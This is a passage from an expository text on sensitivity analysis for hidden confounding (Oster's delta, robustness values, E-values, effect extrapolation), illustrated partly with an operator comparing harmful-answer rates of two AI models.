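The simple formula is exact in large samples if delta is 1 and each control contributes to the treatment in the same proportion as it contributes to the outcome. The second condition always holds when there is only one control. Oster thinks it is very unlikely to hold with several, and presents the formula as a way to build intuition and get a rough answer from published tables.

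To see what goes wrong, write the movement as Oster does in deriving the exact version:

a₁ − a₂ = (confounding from the measured controls) − (remaining bias) × T,

where T is the share of the treatment's variance that the controls explain. The subtracted term is the bias amplification that instruments cause, and it can cancel the movement even when R-squared rises.

The exact version replaces the simple formula with a cubic equation, which also requires T and the variances of the treatment and outcome. The table below applies the equation to the example in which R-squared rises from 0.10 to 0.30, assuming that the short regression contains only the treatment.

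| | Adjusted effect with delta = 1 | Delta that brings the effect to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Simple formula | 0.275 | 2.57 |
| Exact, one control (T = 0.5%) | 0.275 | 2.41 |
| Exact, several controls, T = 10% | 0.15 | 1.25 |
| Exact, several controls, T = 20% | −0.52 | 0.79 |

The two estimates and both R-squared values are the same in every row, so a reader of an ordinary regression table couldn't tell the rows apart. But the result is comfortably robust in the second row and fails in the last. In the published results that Oster re-examined, the simple formula gave the right verdict about 80% of the time, but it understated the bias by about 40% on average. The error was larger where the controls explained much of the treatment.

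The right-hand column gives the delta at which the adjusted effect would be exactly zero. Researchers usually report this number, often under the name "Oster's delta". It is a mistake to calculate it by setting the simple formula to zero and solving for delta, which gives the 2.57 in the first row. *Assessing Omitted Variable Bias when the Controls are Endogenous* (Diegert, Masten and Poirier, 2022) reports that a study in a leading journal appears to have made this mistake, and that several other papers in the top five economics journals made it too.

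### Choosing the maximum R-squared

Setting Rmax to 1 is often too strict. Wages measured in a single week contain errors and accidents that no confounder could predict, so even a complete set of confounders would leave some of the variance unexplained. Only about 9% of the published results that Oster tested would keep their sign with Rmax at 1. (This and the other survival rates for published results cover those whose estimate shrank towards zero when the authors added controls.)

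Oster based a milder standard on randomized experiments. Adding controls moves an experimental estimate only by chance, so a sensible test should let most experimental results through. Oster collected 65 results from experiments in top journals, set delta to 1, and tried different multiples of R₂, the R-squared of the long regression, as the value of Rmax. About 40% of the results survived with Rmax = 1, and 90% survived with Rmax = 1.3 × R₂. Oster's "1.3 rule" therefore sets Rmax to the smaller of 1.3 × R₂ and 1. About 45% of the non-experimental results pass it.

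The number 1.3 depends on fairly arbitrary choices. The 2014 revision of the working paper used 76 experimental results, required 95% of them to survive, and arrived at 2.2. More fundamentally, the rule is based on how far estimates drift by chance in economics experiments, which depends partly on how large those experiments were. It doesn't measure how much hidden confounders explain in any particular dataset.

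The choice of Rmax greatly changes the adjusted effect in the worked example. When R-squared rises only to 0.11, the 1.3 rule sets Rmax to 0.143, and the adjusted effect is 0.285 instead of −4.0. Both figures follow published conventions, so an analyst could report either.

Rare outcomes make Rmax even harder to choose. In the two-model example, a regression that included users' intentions would have an R-squared of about 3.5%. Even harm-seekers get a harmful answer only 5% of the time, and nothing in the example predicts which of their prompts will succeed. Rmax = 1 is therefore far too high. But the regression without intent has an R-squared of about 0.1%, so the 1.3 rule would put Rmax at 0.13%, which is far too low. An operator would need other evidence about how predictable harmful answers are.

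Setting Rmax = 1 isn't always the cautious choice either. In *The Effect of Omitted Variables on the Sign of Regression Coefficients*, Masten and Poirier (2022) cite a proof by Basu that the delta needed for a zero effect doesn't always fall as Rmax rises. A lower Rmax can make a result look less robust, so the two recommend trying a range of values.

### Why should delta be at most 1?

Oster suggests limiting delta to between 0 and 1. The analyst then reports the range from the long estimate to the adjusted effect at delta = 1 and checks whether it includes zero. In the first worked example, the simple formula gives a range from 0.275 to 0.45. The lower limit of 0 is an assumption, because it excludes hidden confounders related to the treatment in the opposite direction from the measured ones.

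One argument for the upper limit is that researchers usually collect the confounders they consider most important, so what they leave out should matter less. Another is that the hidden index contains only what the measured covariates can't predict, which removes part of its influence. Oster also tested the limit on data with known answers.

The argument about data collection is plausible when an economist has designed a survey or searched for the best controls, but it is much weaker for deployment logs. WildChat has country, browser and language fields because web requests include them, and nobody chose them as the most likely causes of both model choice and harmful answers. An operator would need a separate argument for assuming that delta is at most 1.

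Altonji and colleagues justified a delta of 1 differently, by assuming that the measured covariates are a random draw from all the factors that matter. The hidden factors should then be related to the treatment in much the same way as the measured ones. The random-draw assumption is also hard to believe about a log, which systematically records technical facts and omits motives.

Delta also doesn't measure quite what its usual description suggests. Masten and Poirier summarise an argument by Cinelli and Hazlett for the case of one measured and one hidden confounder, unrelated to each other and measured on the same scale. Delta then equals

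(hidden ÷ measured strength of link with treatment) / (hidden ÷ measured strength of link with outcome).

Delta is 1 when the hidden confounder is ten times as strongly linked to both the treatment and the outcome as the observed confounders are (10/10), and also when it is a tenth as strongly linked to both. "Equal selection" can therefore describe a hidden confounder that is far more important than anything in the data. Rmax does capture the difference, because the stronger confounder would explain much more of the outcome, but this makes the choice of Rmax even more important, and most analysts take it from a rule of thumb.

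### Controls related to the hidden confounders

Oster's derivation assumes that the measured covariates are uncorrelated with the hidden confounders, which is rarely realistic. In a study of education and wages, parents' schooling is a natural control, but it is probably correlated with the pupil's unmeasured ability. In a chatbot log, users' countries may be correlated with what they want.

Oster splits the hidden index into a part that the measured covariates predict and a remainder that they don't, and defines delta using the remainder. The mathematics still works, but delta now depends partly on how strongly the measured and hidden variables are correlated, which nobody knows.

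Diegert, Masten and Poirier (2025), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Comparing Sensitivity Parameters*, tested the benchmark of 1 for delta, the measure of relative selection. They used data on 22 characteristics of American counties, such as rainfall, elevation and railway access. Because they had all 22, they could calculate the true delta for each of the 705,432 ways to treat 11 as measured and 11 as hidden. These divisions hide covariates without regard to importance, so a good measure of relative selection should usually be close to 1. Ignoring its sign, delta had a median of 1.12, but a quarter of the values were below 0.47 and a quarter were above 2.28.

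They did the same for an alternative measure, r. To calculate it, they regressed the treatment on the measured and hidden confounders together and used the coefficients to form one index for each group. The ratio r is the standard deviation of the hidden index divided by that of the measured index. The table gives the share of divisions in which each measure was at most 1, meaning that the hidden variables appeared no more important than the measured ones.

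| | 19 of 22 measured | 11 of 22 measured | 3 of 22 measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delta (ignoring sign) at most 1 | 28.7% | 45.8% | 49.5% |
| r at most 1 | 99.2% | 50.0% | 0.8% |

When only three covariates were hidden, r was almost always below 1, as it should be, while delta was usually above 1. With 11 covariates on each side, r must fall below 1 50% of the time, because swapping the measured and hidden groups turns r into 1/r. The narrow spread of r in that case, a standard deviation of 0.23, is more informative.

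The comparison is somewhat unfair as a test of delta, since Oster's method accounts for the number of hidden confounders partly through Rmax. But researchers treat a delta of 1 as the dividing line between fragile and robust results, and in these data delta is often far from 1 even when the two groups are equally large and chosen at random.

An analyst using r needs no assumption about whether the measured and hidden variables are correlated. For a positive estimate, the largest r that still guarantees an effect of at least zero is

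r* = √( P / (P + T/(1 − T)) ),

where T is again the share of the treatment's variance that the measured covariates explain. P is the share of the outcome's variance left over after adjusting for the covariates that the treatment explains. In the worked example with T = 10%, P is about 9.4% and r* is 0.68. The positive sign is safe as long as the hidden confounders are at most 68% as strongly related to the treatment as the measured ones.

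The movement from 0.50 to 0.45 doesn't appear in this formula. Diegert and colleagues' basic method uses measured covariates as a standard of comparison but doesn't require a stable estimate or even a short regression. The movement matters only if the analyst also limits how strongly hidden confounders affect the outcome.

Diegert and colleagues reanalysed a 2020 study by Bazzi, Fiszbein and Gebresilasse, who found that American counties with a longer frontier history are more opposed to government redistribution today. Bazzi and colleagues reported a delta with an absolute value well above 1 for every outcome and concluded that hidden confounders were unlikely to explain the results.

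| Outcome | Delta for zero effect, as published | Delta, recalculated | r* | r*, also limiting effects on the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to cut spending on the poor | 16.01 | 2.28 | 2.8% | 54.1% |
| Wants to cut welfare spending | 3.10 | 3.05 | 3.1% | 74.4% |
| Wants to reduce debt by cutting spending | 5.89 | 2.58 | 5.9% | 83.9% |
| County property tax rate | −27.45 | 90.7 | 72.6% | 91.8% |
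| Republican vote share | −8.55 | −23.3 | 80.4% | 95.9% |

All five results pass the usual test with the recalculated deltas, but their r* values differ widely. For the survey question on spending on the poor, a hidden confounder only 2.8% as strong as the measured covariates could overturn the result, and each of the ten measured covariates is stronger than that relative to the other nine. For the Republican vote share, r* is 80.4%, and only one of the ten covariates exceeds it.

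The r* values are pessimistic because they allow hidden confounders to have an effect of any size on the outcome. In the last column, Diegert and colleagues apply the same limit to the outcome as to the treatment. The survey results then look much more robust, though whether 54% is enough is a matter of judgment.

Comparing hidden confounders with measured ones is useful only if the measured ones matter. Suppose the covariates in the operator's log explain just 0.01% of the variance in which model people use. The false gap of 0.39 points would then have a high r*, about 95%, but only because the measured covariates are so weak. User intent, the hidden confounder in that example, explains 2.8% of the variance, so its r is about 1,700%, many times the limit.

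### Reversing the sign

Masten and Poirier point out that reversing an effect's sign can take much less hidden confounding than bringing the effect to zero. This is possible because Oster's exact equation is cubic, so up to three different effects can fit the same data and the same delta. As delta changes, a negative solution can appear without any solution having passed through zero.

Their main example is a 2017 study of 229 German towns and cities by Satyanath, Voigtländer and Voth. Places with more clubs and associations per resident had more people joining the Nazi party, with an estimated effect of 0.17. With Rmax at 1, a negative effect fits the data when delta is 0.586. The result looks extraordinarily robust if judged only by the delta that would make the effect zero, which is −32. The possible effects near delta = 1 are as follows.

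| Delta | Effects that fit the data |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 |
| 0.99 | −18.66, −0.09, 1.74 |
| 1 | −0.09, 1.89 |
| 1.01 | −0.08, 2.13, 15.64 |

The simple formula gives 0.53 at delta = 1, but that figure does not show how unstable the answer is. Masten and Poirier prove that the delta needed to reverse the sign is never above 1 unless the analyst adds further assumptions, so without them no result can exceed a standard of 1 for the robustness of its sign.

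The extreme values arise because the method permits a hidden confounder that, together with the measured covariates, almost completely determines who gets the treatment. Hardly any variation is then left for comparing otherwise similar treated and untreated cases, so the coefficients can become enormous. One of Oster's assumptions is that hidden bias isn't large enough to reverse the apparent direction of selection on the measured covariates, which leaves a single solution at delta = 1. For other values of delta, Oster notes that choosing the solution closest to the long estimate is appropriate if one is willing to assume that the bias is fairly small.

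Masten and Poirier would rather have analysts state such a limit openly. A limit on the bias can make a result robust, but not under every choice of Rmax. In the German example, if the bias is at most twice the size of the estimate, the sign is safe up to a delta of 2.83 with Rmax from the 1.3 rule, but only up to 0.68 with Rmax at 1.

The same problem appears in other studies. Masten and Poirier recalculated 29 results from recent papers that passed the usual test under the 1.3 rule. The median delta needed to reduce the effect to zero was 2.46, but the median needed to change its sign was 1.21, even after they ruled out biases more than ten times the size of the estimate.

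For a safety comparison, a change of sign is usually a more serious possibility than an effect of zero. An operator deciding whether to withdraw a new model needs to know whether it could be safer than the old one, and a delta calculated for an effect of exactly zero doesn't show this.

### How published papers use the method

Masten and Poirier also surveyed the 31 papers from 2019 to 2021 in the top five economics journals that used Oster's work. Fourteen reported the delta for a zero effect, and 13 reported an adjusted estimate (two did both). The other six only discussed stability informally and cited Oster in support.

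Few of the papers varied their assumptions about delta and Rmax. Eleven of the 13 papers with adjusted estimates used only a delta of 1, and only three of the 14 that reported a delta tried more than one value of Rmax. None reported the delta needed to change the estimate's sign, although one described its result as the selection needed "to reverse the sign of the results".

Nunn and Wantchekon's 2011 study of the slave trade and mistrust in Africa shows how much can depend on an unstated Rmax. They concluded that selection on unobservables would have to be at least three times as strong as selection on observables to account for their estimates. Oster found that their calculation implicitly assumed hidden confounders would raise R-squared by only as much as the measured ones had. In one regression, the controls had raised it from 0.115 to 0.133, so the assumed maximum was 0.151. With a delta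 of 1, three of the five main estimates kept their sign when Rmax was set this way, but only one did under the 1.3 rule.

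## Other ways to use measured covariates as a yardstick

Oster's method uses only how far the measured covariates move the estimate and how far they raise R-squared. An analyst can also extrapolate the trend in the whole sequence of estimates, or ask how strong a hidden confounder would have to be, relative to one particular measured covariate, to change the conclusion. The E-value, which epidemiologists often report, needs no measured covariates.

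### Extrapolating the sequence of estimates

Loh and Vansteelandt turn the stability check into a forecast, which they call *effect extrapolation*. It works as follows:

1. Build nested confounder sets downwards, as in their method for choosing confounders: from all J measured covariates, keep dropping the one whose removal changes the estimate least. This gives J + 1 sets, each with its own estimate.
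2. Plot the estimates against the number of covariates adjusted for, and fit a natural cubic spline. This is a smooth curve that continues as a straight line beyond the last point.
3. Read the line at J + 1, J + 2 and so on. These values predict the estimate after adjusting for one more confounder, two more, and so on.

In the first step, dropping a covariate may change the estimate through sampling error alone, so Loh and Vansteelandt subtract the estimated sampling variance of the change from the squared change before comparing covariates. They also measure the effect as a difference in average outcomes over the whole population, so non-collapsibility can't change the estimate. They repeat the procedure on 500 randomly perturbed versions of the sequence, extrapolate the ends of the confidence intervals as well, and combine the results into an "uncertainty interval". An analyst can then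 report how many more confounders it would take for the interval to include zero.

The forecast depends on assumptions about how confounders are recorded. Loh and Vansteelandt imagine that each study records some covariates from a large, possibly infinite, pool, and that every confounder has some chance of being recorded. They also assume that researchers record the most influential covariates first, which is why the procedure drops the least influential first. Under these assumptions, the last few steps of the sequence show roughly how the next few unrecorded confounders would change the estimate.

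The AIDS trial compared combinations of two drugs with single drugs. The analysis covers 1,342 patients and 16 covariates, and the outcome is whether a patient's CD4 immune cell count was above 250 after about 96 weeks. Combination therapy raised the share of such patients by about 0.10, with a confidence interval of roughly 0.05 to 0.15, whichever covariates were included. The uncertainty interval still excluded zero after seven hypothetical confounders were added.

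In the observational data on right-heart catheters, the estimated risk of death within 180 days was 0.07 higher with a catheter after adjusting for all 72 covariates (interval 0.03 to 0.11). The uncertainty interval included zero after one extra confounder, and Loh and Vansteelandt conclude that the apparent harm is sensitive to hidden confounding. However, only 4% of the predicted effects were negative after one extra confounder, and 8% after nine. Their conclusion therefore depends more on the width of the intervals than on any clear trend towards zero.

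Simulations show a similar pattern. In one set, Loh and Vansteelandt gave the analyst 12 or 16 measured confounders and hid up to eight others, always the least influential. With 12 measured, eight hidden and a true effect of zero, ordinary adjustment gave an average estimate of 0.05, and extrapolation overshot to −0.05. The extrapolation method's uncertainty intervals contained the truth in 85% of samples, compared with 72% for ordinary confidence intervals. With 16 measured confounders, the figures were 93% and 73%. The extrapolated estimate did not have a lower root mean squared error than ordinary adjustment in any of the 24 scenarios, so the method's main benefit is an interval that contains the truth more often.

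These simulations also suited the method because the hidden confounders were the weakest ones, as the method assumes. In the set just described, every confounder shifted the estimate in the same direction, so the method had a trend to extend.

In the operator's table from the two-model example, adjusting for country, language and hour leaves the false gap at about 0.39 percentage points. The spline through those estimates is flat, so effect extrapolation would predict a gap of 0.39 points after any number of further confounders, with a narrow interval because the log is so large. The prediction is wrong because the most important confounder, users' intentions, is never recorded in the log and so could not be included in the sequence.

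### Bounds based on explained variance

Cinelli and Hazlett calculate how strong hidden confounders would have to be to change a conclusion, rather than forecasting their effect. The "impact times imbalance" formula already does this for a single confounder with natural units, such as living in a village centre, but it is awkward for political attitudes, which have no obvious scale, or for several confounders acting together. Cinelli and Hazlett therefore rewrite it in terms of *partial R-squared*, the share of the remaining variance that a new variable would explain once the other variables are accounted for.

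Let u be the share of the treatment's leftover variance that the hidden confounder explains, after adjusting for the measured covariates. Let v be the share of the outcome's leftover variance that it explains, after adjusting for the covariates and the treatment. Then the size of the bias is

√( v × u / (1 − u) ) × standard error × √df,

where df, the degrees of freedom, is the number of observations minus the number of coefficients in the regression. The formula is exact for one confounder. For a group of confounders it gives an upper limit, even if they interact or have curved relationships with the outcome. This is because the analyst can combine the group into one index that predicts the outcome as well as the whole group does, and the index can't predict the treatment better than the group.

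The *robustness value* summarises the formula in one number. It is the strength at which a confounder equally related to treatment and outcome would bring the estimate to zero. Set u and v both equal to RV, set the bias equal to the estimate, and write f for the estimate's t-value (the estimate divided by its standard error) divided by √df. This gives RV² / (1 − RV) = f², and so

RV = ½ ( √(f⁴ + 4f²) − f² ).

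In the Darfur survey, the t-value is 4.18 with 783 degrees of freedom, so the robustness value is 13.9%. Confounders that explain less than 13.9% of the leftover variance of both injury and attitudes to peace can't account for the whole estimate. Those that explain 7.6% of both could make it statistically insignificant. Cinelli and Hazlett also recommend reporting the partial R-squared of the treatment with the outcome, which is 2.2% here. A confounder that explained all of the leftover variance in attitudes would need to explain 2.2% of the leftover variance in who was injured to reduce the estimate to zero.

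For the operator with two models, the false gap is about 44 standard errors, but its robustness value is only 3.1%. More data raise the t-value but leave f roughly unchanged, so a larger log gives no extra protection against confounding. Users' intentions explain 2.8% of the variance in model choice and 3.4% of the leftover variance in harmful answers. These figures are just below and just above the robustness value, and entering them in the formula gives a bias of 0.392 points, the entire gap.

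Intent makes a harmful answer fifty times as likely in this example, but an analyst used to survey data might conclude from such small shares that intent has little influence.

The formulas also need care when whole organisations, rather than individual prompts, switch models. *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) handles this case by applying the formulas to each group's average outcome.

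### Benchmarking against a measured covariate

To judge whether a confounder of the required strength exists, Cinelli and Hazlett suggest comparing it with a measured covariate, which they call *benchmarking*. The analyst chooses a covariate X and claims that the hidden confounder explains at most k times as much leftover variance as X does. There can be separate multiples for the treatment and the outcome. If X explains a share p of the treatment's leftover variance after adjusting for the other covariates, then

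u = k × p / (1 − p).

The outcome has a similar upper limit,

v ≤ η² × q / (1 − q),

where q is the share of the outcome's leftover variance that X explains, given the treatment and the other covariates, and η (eta) depends on the two multiples and on p. Both formulas concern only the part of the hidden confounder that the measured covariates can't predict.

Cinelli, Ferwerda and Hazlett (2024) apply this to Darfur in their tutorial for the *sensemakr* software, with gender as the benchmark. Militias singled out women for sexual violence but otherwise attacked villagers fairly indiscriminately, so gender was plausibly the strongest influence on who was injured within a village. The original estimate is 0.097. A confounder as strong as gender would reduce it to no less than 0.075, one twice as strong to no less than 0.053, and one three times as strong to no less than 0.030.

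The result depends heavily on the choice of benchmark. If the analyst uses the respondent's village instead, a confounder a tenth as strong as village would reduce the estimate to 0.02, and one a fifth as strong would reverse it to −0.068. Cinelli and colleagues think such a confounder is unlikely, because some villages suffered far worse attacks than others and the regression already adjusts for village. Readers can't check this argument from the regression output, because it is about how the attacks happened.

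Many earlier methods read X's partial R-squared values from the regressions and gave the hidden confounder the same values, but Cinelli and colleagues show in a small example that this fails. In the example, a measured confounder X and a hidden confounder Z are unrelated and have identical effects on treatment and outcome, and the treatment has no effect. Adjusting for X alone gives an estimate of 0.5. By the informal comparison, a confounder just like X would reduce this to 0.31, but the correct answer is zero, which is what the formal bound gives.

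Part of the error arises because the treatment is a collider. Both X and Z raise it, so among people with the same treatment, those with high X tend to have low Z. Leaving Z out therefore makes X's estimated coefficient for the outcome 0.5 instead of 1. The analyst then uses this underestimate as the yardstick.

Like r*, the formal version can still mislead if the measured covariates are unimportant. Cinelli and Hazlett warn that weak covariates make the bounds look better, and they decline to name a robustness value that is safe in general. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025), a review of unsolved problems in causal inference, includes the problem of how to use such comparisons meaningfully.

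### The E-value

For a yes-or-no outcome, analysts often report a *risk ratio*, the risk with the treatment divided by the risk without it. In the two-model example, it is 0.59% / 0.198% = 2.98. Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, describe a hidden confounder by two further risk ratios:

- a, the largest ratio by which any category of the confounder is more common with the treatment than without it;
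- b, the largest ratio between the risks of the outcome in any two categories of the confounder, among people with the same treatment.

They prove that hidden confounding can inflate the risk ratio by at most

a × b / (a + b − 1).

This *bounding factor* applies to any number of confounders of any type, including ones that interact with the treatment. The proof extends a 1959 argument by Cornfield and colleagues, who showed that a hidden factor could explain smokers' higher rate of lung cancer only if the ratio of the factor's prevalence among smokers to its prevalence among nonsmokers was at least as large as the ratio of the two groups' lung cancer rates.

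For users' intentions in the two-model example, a is 10% / 2% = 5 and b is 5% / 0.1% = 50. The bounding factor is

5 × 50 / 54 = 4.6,

which exceeds 2.98, so intent is strong enough to explain the gap. The factor is higher than the actual ratio because it covers the worst case. Confounding would reach 4.6 if harm-seekers sent all of the new model's prompts and a fifth of the old one's.

The *E-value* is the smallest number that a and b would both have to reach, if they were equal, to explain the whole risk ratio. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) gives Ding and VanderWeele's bound as the theoretical basis for it. For a risk ratio RR above 1,

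E-value = RR + √( RR × (RR − 1) ).

Here it is 2.98 + √(2.98 × 1.98) = 5.4, so the larger of a and b must be at least 5.4. If b is 50, a confounder needs a ratio of only 3.1 with model choice. The 5.4 figure therefore doesn't rule out intent, whose ratio with model choice is 5.

An E-value is the risk ratio on another scale, so adjusting for more covariates changes the E-value only by changing the estimate. In the operator's table, the estimate hardly changes from column to column, so the E-value hardly changes either.

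The same false gap therefore looks robust by its E-value of 5.4 but fragile by its robustness value of 3.1%. The two values are consistent because a rare outcome makes ratios large and shares of variance small. Cinelli and Hazlett note that the E-value is only approximate for effects other than risk ratios, while the robustness value is exact for linear regression. An operator who compares differences in rates but thinks about users in ratios may want both.

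### When a proxy stands in for the confounder

Analysts often adjust for a *proxy*, a measured variable that imperfectly reflects a hidden confounder. For example, an operator might run a classifier that flags prompts as malicious. Suppose it flags half of harm-seekers' prompts and 2% of everyone else's, whichever model they use. Adjusting for the flag reduces the false gap from 0.39 to 0.30 points, which leaves about three quarters of the bias.

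Dalal, Horng and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Measured Covariates in Assessing Sensitivity to Unmeasured Confounding*, derive a formula for the remaining bias in a linear model. The proxy equals the hidden confounder plus random noise, and the proxy and the treatment have no connection except through that confounder. After adjusting for the proxy,

bias = γ × (variance of the noise) × s / (leftover variance of the treatment),

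where γ is the effect of the hidden confounder on the outcome, s is the slope from regressing the treatment on the proxy, and the leftover variance comes from the same regression. Nobody can observe γ or the noise, but the data do give s and the leftover variance. The bias is larger if the proxy strongly predicts the treatment and leaves little of its variation unexplained.

Two simulated studies with 1,000 observations each show what standard summaries can miss. The proxies are all equally noisy and the hidden confounder affects the outcome equally in both studies, but the confounder influences the treatment much more strongly in study 1.

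| | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated effect | 3.48 | 3.32 |
| Standard error | 0.054 | 0.050 |
| Robustness value | 83.3% | 83.8% |
| True effect | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Bias predicted by the formula | 1.00 | 0.29 |

A reader who saw only the first three rows would trust the two studies about equally, yet the first overstates the effect by 45% and the second by 11%. The robustness values are not wrong, since both true effects are well above zero. But they measure only how much confounding it would take to eliminate an effect, and studies with the same value can have very different amounts of actual confounding.

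Dalal and colleagues suggest reporting the ratio of s to the leftover variance of the treatment, and compare this ratio between American health surveys from 1971–74 and 2015–16. They use a poverty index as a proxy for social position. Among men in the earlier survey, the index had almost no relationship with smoking, and the ratio was close to zero. In the later survey, the interval for the ratio ran from −0.350 to −0.215. They conclude that estimates of smoking's effect on lung cancer are more exposed to hidden confounding in recent data.

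The size of that change depends on the index having the same scale in both surveys, because the ratio changes with the proxy's units. But the C-statistic, which has no units, supports the same conclusion. It is the chance that a model gives a random smoker a higher predicted probability of smoking than a random non-smoker, and it rose from 0.61 to about 0.70 among men.

### Summaries that improve as the bias grows

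In the bachelor's thesis *Benchmarking the Unobserved* (Delft University of Technology), Popdonchev (2026) tested formal benchmarking on simulated data. The data had 2,000 observations, a true effect of 1, five unrelated covariates of equal strength, and a hidden confounder unrelated to any of them. Popdonchev varied the confounder's coefficients from half to twice those of a covariate, ran 250 trials at each of 50 strengths, and recorded how often the true bias fell within the largest benchmark bound with k = 1.

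The bound nearly always contained the bias when the confounder was weak. How often it did so fell below 95% at a relative strength of about 0.80, crossed 50% at 0.94, and was about 29% at 1.0. A strong confounder adds variance that the covariates can't explain, so each covariate accounts for a smaller share of the total, and the bound shrinks slightly while the bias grows. When Popdonchev made one covariate much stronger than the other four, the 50% crossing moved to 1.43, so the margin of safety looked wider even though the confounder hadn't changed.

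The bound predictably fails once the confounder is stronger than the benchmark, because k = 1 assumes that it isn't. When strength is measured in the bound's own units, the bound fails for both sets of covariates at a ratio of about 1, and Popdonchev points out that coverage below that ratio is guaranteed by definition. The more useful finding is that five statistics the analyst would see did not indicate when the bound failed. The robustness value, its version for statistical significance, the partial R-squared of the treatment with the outcome, the adjusted estimate and the adjusted t-value all increased as the confounder grew.

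This is because confounding that exaggerates an effect also makes the effect look harder to explain away, as the two-model example shows. Suppose more harm-seekers move to the new model, so that they make up 20% of its traffic instead of 10%. Its harm rate rises to 1.08%. The E-value of the gap rises from 5.4 to 10.4 and the robustness value from 3.1% to 5.4%, although the models still behave identically.

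Popdonchev could restore the bound at a relative strength of 1.0 by giving the confounder a correlation of about 0.3 with one of the covariates. In practice nobody knows that correlation. The thesis therefore advises analysts to explain which measured covariate the hidden confounder should resemble, and to report results for several multiples, such as 1, 2, 3 and 5. Its simulations don't cover correlated covariates, which are normal in real data.

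### What the analyst has to believe

| Method | What the analyst must assume about hidden confounders | What the analyst can then conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Effect extrapolation | They come from the same pool as the recorded covariates and matter less | A predicted effect after adjusting for a given number of them |
| Benchmarking | They are at most k times as strong as a chosen covariate | The largest bias they could cause |
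| Robustness value | Nothing to calculate it, but a limit on explained variance to call a result safe | Whether confounders within that limit could remove the effect |
| E-value | Nothing to calculate it, but a limit on two risk ratios to call a result safe | Whether confounders within that limit could remove the effect |

Loh and Vansteelandt object that the usual sensitivity analyses can never be reassuring, because they allow for a worst case even when a researcher has recorded every confounder. They also object that these analyses make no use of what a long, stable sequence of estimates might reveal. Cinelli and Hazlett regard sensitivity analysis as a way to organise an argument, in which critics must describe a confounder strong enough to change the conclusion and defenders must explain why it is implausible.

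Loh and Vansteelandt's objection is strongest when researchers chose a rich set of covariates for their relevance, as in the catheter study. Effect extrapolation works poorly on a deployment log, because the log's few covariates are by-products of web traffic. The thresholds are more useful there, because the operator can use them to decide what to look for. The operator knows that a ratio of 3.1 with model choice would be enough for a confounder as harmful as intent, so they could have people read 1,000 random prompts from each model. If intent is visible in the text, the readers would find about 100 prompts from harm-seekers for the new model and 20 for the old one.

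## How the check has fared against randomized experiments

Observational data alone can't show whether a stable estimate is right, but sometimes a randomized experiment has measured the same effect. Researchers can then set aside the experiment's control group, estimate the effect from non-random comparisons while adjusting for more and more covariates, and compare the results with the experimental estimate. Most of these studies were designed to test adjustment methods rather than the stability check, but their results show how the check would have performed.

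### Oster's two tests

Oster first tested the proportional selection method on survey data about wages and education, altered so that the true effect of schooling on wages was known. Oster regressed wages on education, work experience, sex and eight family background variables, then replaced the real wages with the regression's predictions plus random noise. In the altered data, a year of schooling raises wages by about 9%, and nothing outside the regression confounds that effect. Oster then hid different combinations of up to six of the eight background variables.

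The range Oster recommends reporting contained the true effect in the 83% of the 211 combinations where delta was between 0 and 1. The ordinary confidence interval around the long estimate contained it in only 62% of the 211. Delta exceeded 1 in 32 combinations, so the range missed the true effect. In about 90% of those, the hidden confounders included the education of at least one parent, which is an especially important confounder.

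The test conditions favored the method. The hidden variables came from the same list of family characteristics as the measured ones, so they were likely to resemble each other. Oster also used the true maximum R-squared, about 0.45, which an analyst would not normally know. With a maximum of 1, the adjusted effects were systematically too low, some extremely so, even with the correct delta.

The second test used real associations between mothers' behaviour and their children's outcomes. In the survey, breastfeeding and drinking during pregnancy were associated with higher child IQ, and low birth weight with lower IQ. Smoking and drinking during pregnancy were associated with lower birth weight. All five associations stayed statistically significant after adjustment for social background. Oster consulted randomized trials and research reviews, and judged only two to be causal: low birth weight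 lowers IQ, and smoking lowers birth weight.

Coefficient movement was a poor guide to which associations were causal. When Oster added the controls, the estimate for the spurious link between drinking and birth weight moved by only 10%, while the estimate for the causal link between low birth weight and IQ moved by 30%. The proportional selection method, which also uses R-squared, excluded zero for the two causal links and no others. This result used maximum R-squared values taken from sibling comparisons, 0.61 for IQ and 0.53 for birth weight. With a maximum of 1, the method would have rejected all five associations. Five associations are also too few to say how often the method works.

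The method can reject a correct answer too. In a randomized study of a job recruitment programme, adding controls changed the estimated effect on children's body mass index from 0.24 to 0.20 and raised R-squared from 0.007 to 0.017. With delta and the maximum R-squared both set to 1, the adjusted effect is −3.73. Oster considers this implausible because the programme was randomized and the groups passed the usual balance tests.

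### Links shared on Facebook

Web platforms' logs are the most similar to AI deployment logs, and platforms can run very large experiments. In *Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects*, Eckles and Bakshy (2017) studied whether seeing a friend share a link makes people share it themselves. Facebook had randomly withheld friends' posts for a small percentage of user-link pairs. Users shared 0.130% of the links they saw a friend share, but only 0.019% when Facebook withheld the friend's post, so seeing the post made sharing 6.8 times as likely.

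Eckles and Bakshy then replaced the experimental control group with 677 million ordinary pairs in which the user had not seen a friend share the link. This comparison is confounded because friends have similar interests. Someone whose friends share articles from a newspaper probably reads that newspaper anyway. Eckles and Bakshy adjusted for covariates by comparing pairs with similar *propensity scores*, which are estimated probabilities of treatment given the covariates.

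| Covariates | Times as likely to share | Extra shares per 100,000 views |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5 | 125.7 |
| Age and gender | 22.4 | 124.5 |
| + general Facebook use and sharing | 20.0 | 123.8 |
| + earlier sharing from the same site | 8.8 | 115.4 |
| + earlier sharing from 3,703 other sites | 7.4 | 112.8 |
| Experiment | 6.8 | 111.1 |

Adjustment brings the ratio closer to the true value, but most of the change comes from one covariate, the number of links from the same site that the user had shared in the previous six months. Without it, an analyst would have estimated a ratio of about 20, nearly three times the true one. Once Eckles and Bakshy had adjusted for same-site sharing, age and gender, adding the general covariates changed the ratio only from 8.9 to 8.8, which was still about 30% too high.

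The difference, in the last column, looks far more stable than the ratio. Between the first and third rows, it falls by only 1.5%, while the ratio falls by 30%. Sharing without a friend's post is so rare that the difference can't go much above 130 per 100,000, however bad the confounding. Risk ratios are therefore worth checking as well as differences when outcomes are rare. Unlike odds ratios, risk ratios don't change just because the analyst adds a perfectly balanced covariate. The error that remains in the third row also looks much smaller in the difference, which is 11% too high, than in the ratio, which is almost 200% too high.

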